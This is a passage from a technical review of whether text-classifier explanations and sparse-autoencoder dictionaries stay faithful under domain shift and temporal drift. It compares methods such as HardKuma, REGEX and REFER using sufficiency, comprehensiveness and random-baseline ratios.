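These counts make the models look more alike than they are, because a significance test with five runs per model can miss a gap of several points. Similar scores can also both be poor. After training on IMDB, HardKuma scored 47.2 on Yelp and the full-text model scored 41.0, on a task with only two possible answers. After training on Yelp, HardKuma scored 73.3 on IMDB, well below the full-text model's 84.5. FRESH usually scored higher than HardKuma, but it uses BERT, while HardKuma uses a smaller, older type of network.

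The share of words that HardKuma's selector chose also depended on its training data. It selected 57 percent of the words in SST sentences when trained on SST, but only 14 percent when trained on Yelp. An explanation's length can therefore reflect the selector's training data more than the amount of evidence in the text.

As in a model's original domain, good accuracy from selected words doesn't rule out encoding.

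### Why a faithfulness score can rise

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful in new domains. They scored five attribution methods on BERT classifiers, using versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that adjust for how the classifier responds to a blank text:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop with only the selected words) / (drop with a blank text)

normalised comprehensiveness = (drop without the selected words) / (drop with a blank text)

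Each drop is the fall in the classifier's confidence in its original answer. Higher scores are better for both measures. If the confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on the selected words alone, 0.60 on the text without them and 0.50 on a blank text, both scores are 0.75.

Many scores were higher in the new domain. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, was the best attribution method. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the method's sufficiency was 0.32 on Yelp and 0.45 on SST. But words chosen at random also scored higher on SST (0.41, compared with 0.23 on Yelp), so most of the rise was unrelated to the explanations.

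One possible cause is lower confidence. If the example classifier's confidence in an answer is only 0.60, blanking the text lowers it by 0.10. Hiding words that lower the confidence by 0.04 then gives a comprehensiveness of 0.40. The same change would give 0.10 if the confidence were 0.90.

Another possible cause is the bias that Sridhar and colleagues found in tests that hide features. They measure it by how much hiding random features changes the mix of a classifier's answers. If missing words push a classifier towards "negative", hiding any words lowers its confidence in positive answers, so comprehensiveness will be higher in a domain with more positive reviews, whichever words the explainer selects.

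The remedy is to compare each score with the score of random explanations on the same data. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommended this comparison, and a follow-up study expressed it as a ratio. For example, an explainer might score 0.60 in its original domain, where random words score 0.30, and 0.66 in a new domain, where random words score 0.55. Its raw score is higher in the new domain, but its advantage over random words is smaller, because the ratio falls from 0.60/0.30 = 2.0 to 0.66/0.55 = 1.2.

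The same thing happened in the transfer from Yelp to SST, where the ratio for scaled attention fell from 1.4 to 1.1. But the ratio for comprehensiveness rose from 2.1 to 2.3 in the transfer from SST to IMDB. Dividing scaled attention's sufficiency by the random score reverses the direction of change in about half of the 12 transfers, and the reversals occur in both directions.

Some methods did no better than choosing words at random. For a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.22 for plain attention and 0.25 for DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. Scaled attention scored 0.51.

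A ratio also has a ceiling. Normalised sufficiency can't exceed 1, so if random words score 0.55, even a perfect explanation has a ratio of only 1.8. It is safer to report both scores along with the ratio, or to calculate how much of the possible improvement over chance the explainer achieved:

(score − random score) / (1 − random score)

In the invented example, this falls from 0.43 to 0.24, which agrees with the ratio.

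### Data from later years

A predictor also meets unfamiliar data when the world changes after training. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained classifiers on the older part of six datasets. They tested them on texts from the same years and from two later periods, with eight attribution methods and scores divided by the random score. The results for scaled attention include two opposite patterns:

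| Test data | Classifier's F1 | Sufficiency ratio | Comprehensiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks, same period | 71.1 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| Fact-checks, 2019–20 | 70.6 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| Fact-checks, 2020–21 | 73.5 | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| Music reviews, same period | 69.3 | 1.31 | 2.71 |
| Music reviews, 2016 | 63.7 | 1.19 | 2.63 |
| Music reviews, 2017–18 | 58.2 | 1.16 | 2.52 |

The classifier stayed accurate on the fact-checks, but its explanations became little better than random words. On the music reviews, it lost 11 points while the explanations nearly kept their advantage. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the first problem and might have blamed the explanations for the second.

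Scaled attention did not beat random words by a large margin on the later fact-checks, although Zhao and colleagues write that it did in every setting. They also found that it selected different words on those fact-checks. "Web" and "site" were common in the older fact-checks, and "video" and "social" in the newest ones.

Models that predict from selected words mostly lost accuracy along with full-text models. On the music reviews, HardKuma's score fell from 65.8 to 52.1 and its full-text counterpart's from 66.4 to 54.4. Zhao and colleagues advise using HardKuma on later data only if it matched the full-text model on data from the training period.

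They also found that two tests of an explanation conflicted. On news topics, the words DeepLift selected were less sufficient than random ones, with a ratio of 0.93, while a gradient method's words had a ratio of 1.32. Yet a new classifier reached an F1 of 86.7 when trained on DeepLift's words and 81.5 when trained on the gradient method's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency can't be trusted, but this goes too far because the two tests concern different models. Sufficiency measures how the original classifier responds to fragments it never trained on, while the new classifier's F1 measures how much information the fragments contain, including anything encoded in the choice of words.

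### REGEX: a more robust predictor

These studies applied attribution methods to ordinary classifiers. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, asked whether training could make explanations more faithful in new domains. Their method, REGEX, makes the predictor less sensitive to small changes in the input and shifts its attention towards the words that integrated gradients rates as important.

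They tested REGEX with the same six datasets and five attribution methods as Chrysostomou and Aletras. Compared with an ordinary classifier, the raw scores were higher in the following share of comparisons:

| | Original domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 30 of 30 | 53 of 55 |
| Comprehensiveness | 23 of 30 | 37 of 55 |

Some gains were large. For a classifier trained on Yelp, DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.63 on Yelp and from 0.23 to 0.70 on IMDB. But comprehensiveness fell in 16 of the comparisons in new domains and tied in two, so the abstract's claim of an improvement "in all settings" isn't correct.

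Training also changed the random scores, but this makes little difference to the conclusion for film and restaurant reviews. When divided by the random score, sufficiency in new domains still improved in 29 of 30 comparisons.

The results on Amazon reviews are harder to interpret. For a classifier trained on groceries and tested on musical instruments, scaled attention's sufficiency rose from 0.42 to 0.81, while that of random words rose from 0.17 to 0.55. The ratio of the two fell from 2.5 to 1.5, but with random words at 0.55 it could not have been above 1.8, because the maximum score is 1. Scaled attention's share of the possible improvement over random words rose from 0.30 to 0.58, so its explanations probably got better.

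In the same transfer, three other methods (plain attention and two gradient methods) had sufficiency scores of 0.50 to 0.53, slightly below the random score, and their comprehensiveness was about the same as for random words. Before REGEX training, all three had beaten random words on both measures. They were also no better than chance on the grocery reviews themselves, so the new domain didn't cause this failure.

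Most of the benefit seems to come from the robustness training. On SST, DeepLift's sufficiency was 0.71 with the full method, 0.64 without the part that uses explanations, and 0.42 without the robustness part, the same as with an ordinary classifier. A robust predictor responds less erratically to missing words, which would explain why random selections also became more sufficient. The REGEX classifier was often slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. On full texts from new domains, its F1 was lower in nine of 12 transfers, by up to 3.6 points.

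### REFER: joint training with human highlights

REFER (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains a selector and a predictor together. Its loss rewards correct answers, good sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and selections that agree with the words people highlighted. The predictor receives the full text when it answers, and the selected words serve as the explanation.

The training data, e-SNLI, consists of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini then tested the model on MNLI, which has more varied texts, on edited MNLI pairs with changed answers, and on HANS, whose pairs mislead models that rely on shared words. The table compares REFER without and with the explanation terms in its loss. For sufficiency, lower is better here:

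| Test data | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.205 → 0.059 | 0.243 → 0.329 | 90.5 → 90.3 |
| MNLI | 0.206 → 0.109 | 0.212 → 0.310 | 74.7 → 74.1 |
| Edited MNLI | 0.226 → 0.091 | 0.210 → 0.321 | 82.7 → 82.1 |
| HANS | 0.305 → 0.071 | 0.272 → 0.320 | 67.1 → 66.1 |

Both faithfulness scores improved on every dataset, and most of the gain remained when the domain changed. But on MNLI the gain in sufficiency was about a third smaller than on e-SNLI, and on HANS the gain in comprehensiveness was only slightly more than half as large. Accuracy fell slightly on every dataset. Agreement with human highlights dropped from 0.79 on e-SNLI to 0.62 on 50 MNLI pairs that the researchers marked themselves.

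Some of the loss of faithfulness on MNLI comes from the predictor's mistakes. REFER was wrong on 10 percent of e-SNLI pairs and 26 percent of MNLI pairs. On e-SNLI, the average sufficiency was 0.049 for correct answers and 0.157 for wrong ones. If those two averages had stayed the same on MNLI, the additional mistakes would have raised the overall average from 0.059 to about 0.077. It actually rose to 0.109, so roughly two-thirds of the increase has some other cause.

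The evidence is weaker for REFER than for REGEX because REFER's training optimised the same two measures that the test used, and the comparison did not include random explanations. In one transfer, REGEX training tripled the score of random explanations, so REFER's training may also have changed how the predictor responds to any missing words. Scoring random selections with both versions of the model would show whether it did.

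### Finding out which part failed

When an explanation gets worse on new data, the cause may be the explainer or a model that behaves erratically on that data. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticise tests that compare the explanations of two similar inputs while largely ignoring differences in the model's outputs. If the outputs differ, a faithful explanation may have to differ too, and the explainer then scores badly because of a weakness in the model.

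Another mistake is to judge an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the truth instead of with the predictor. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a network trained on Californian house prices in middle-income districts, and a linear model trained to imitate it. In the tenth of districts with the highest incomes, the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and the linear model's error was 0.09 lower than the network's. The linear model predicted these prices better because it failed to copy the network's mistakes, so its lower error doesn't make it a more faithful explanation.

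A more direct approach is to freeze the predictor and refit only the explainer on inputs from the new domain. This needs no correct labels if the explainer learns from the predictor's outputs. If faithfulness recovers, the old explainer caused at least part of the drop. To check that the extra training alone didn't cause the improvement, researchers can refit another copy of the explainer on the same amount of original data. If the refitted explainer still does no better than random selections, the predictor's behavior on the new data may have no short explanation.

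A quicker check for an amortised explainer is to run the slow method it approximates on a few new inputs and see whether the amortisation error has grown. A jointly trained selector and predictor are harder to evaluate separately because the predictor's input depends on the selector's choices.

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test the faithfulness of trained explainers on new kinds of data. Models that learned to disclose one kind of influence hardly learned to disclose another in self-explanation training. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) tests its models on many unfamiliar datasets, but they learn to reproduce explanations written by people, which rewards plausibility rather than faithfulness.

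The clearest recent test of faithfulness is in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studies sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes a language model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, where each entry is a direction in activation space. A transcoder uses such a dictionary to predict the output of one component of the model from its input. On new kinds of text, the model may use directions that the dictionary represents poorly.

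Lim and colleagues kept the language model fixed, along with the part of the explainer that decides which entries are active. They adjusted only the dictionary's directions, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text. Comprehensiveness here is the drop in the model's output when the 32 most important entries are removed, scaled so that values above 1 are possible. For a transcoder on GPT-2 Small, it changed as follows:

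| New text | Original explainer | Adjusted explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from after the model's training | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| Financial filings | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| Prompts that encourage false answers | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Because the language model didn't change, the improvement must come from the explainer. But on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, a sparse autoencoder's score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. The comparisons cover only the new texts, so they don't show how far faithfulness had fallen, or whether the same adjustment would have helped on text like the training data.

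The theory behind the method explains only part of the result. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch between the directions the dictionary covers and those the model uses most. They prove that a larger mismatch means a greater avoidable loss of information about the activations. But on the prompts that encourage false answers, removing all of the mismatch lowered comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.44. Comprehensiveness reached 0.96 only after a further step refitted the dictionary to the new activations and allowed some mismatch to return.

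The adjustment can also make old labels unreliable. Each entry still responds to the same inputs, but changing its direction can change its effect on the model's output. A label such as "legal language" that researchers gave an entry on the original text therefore needs checking again.
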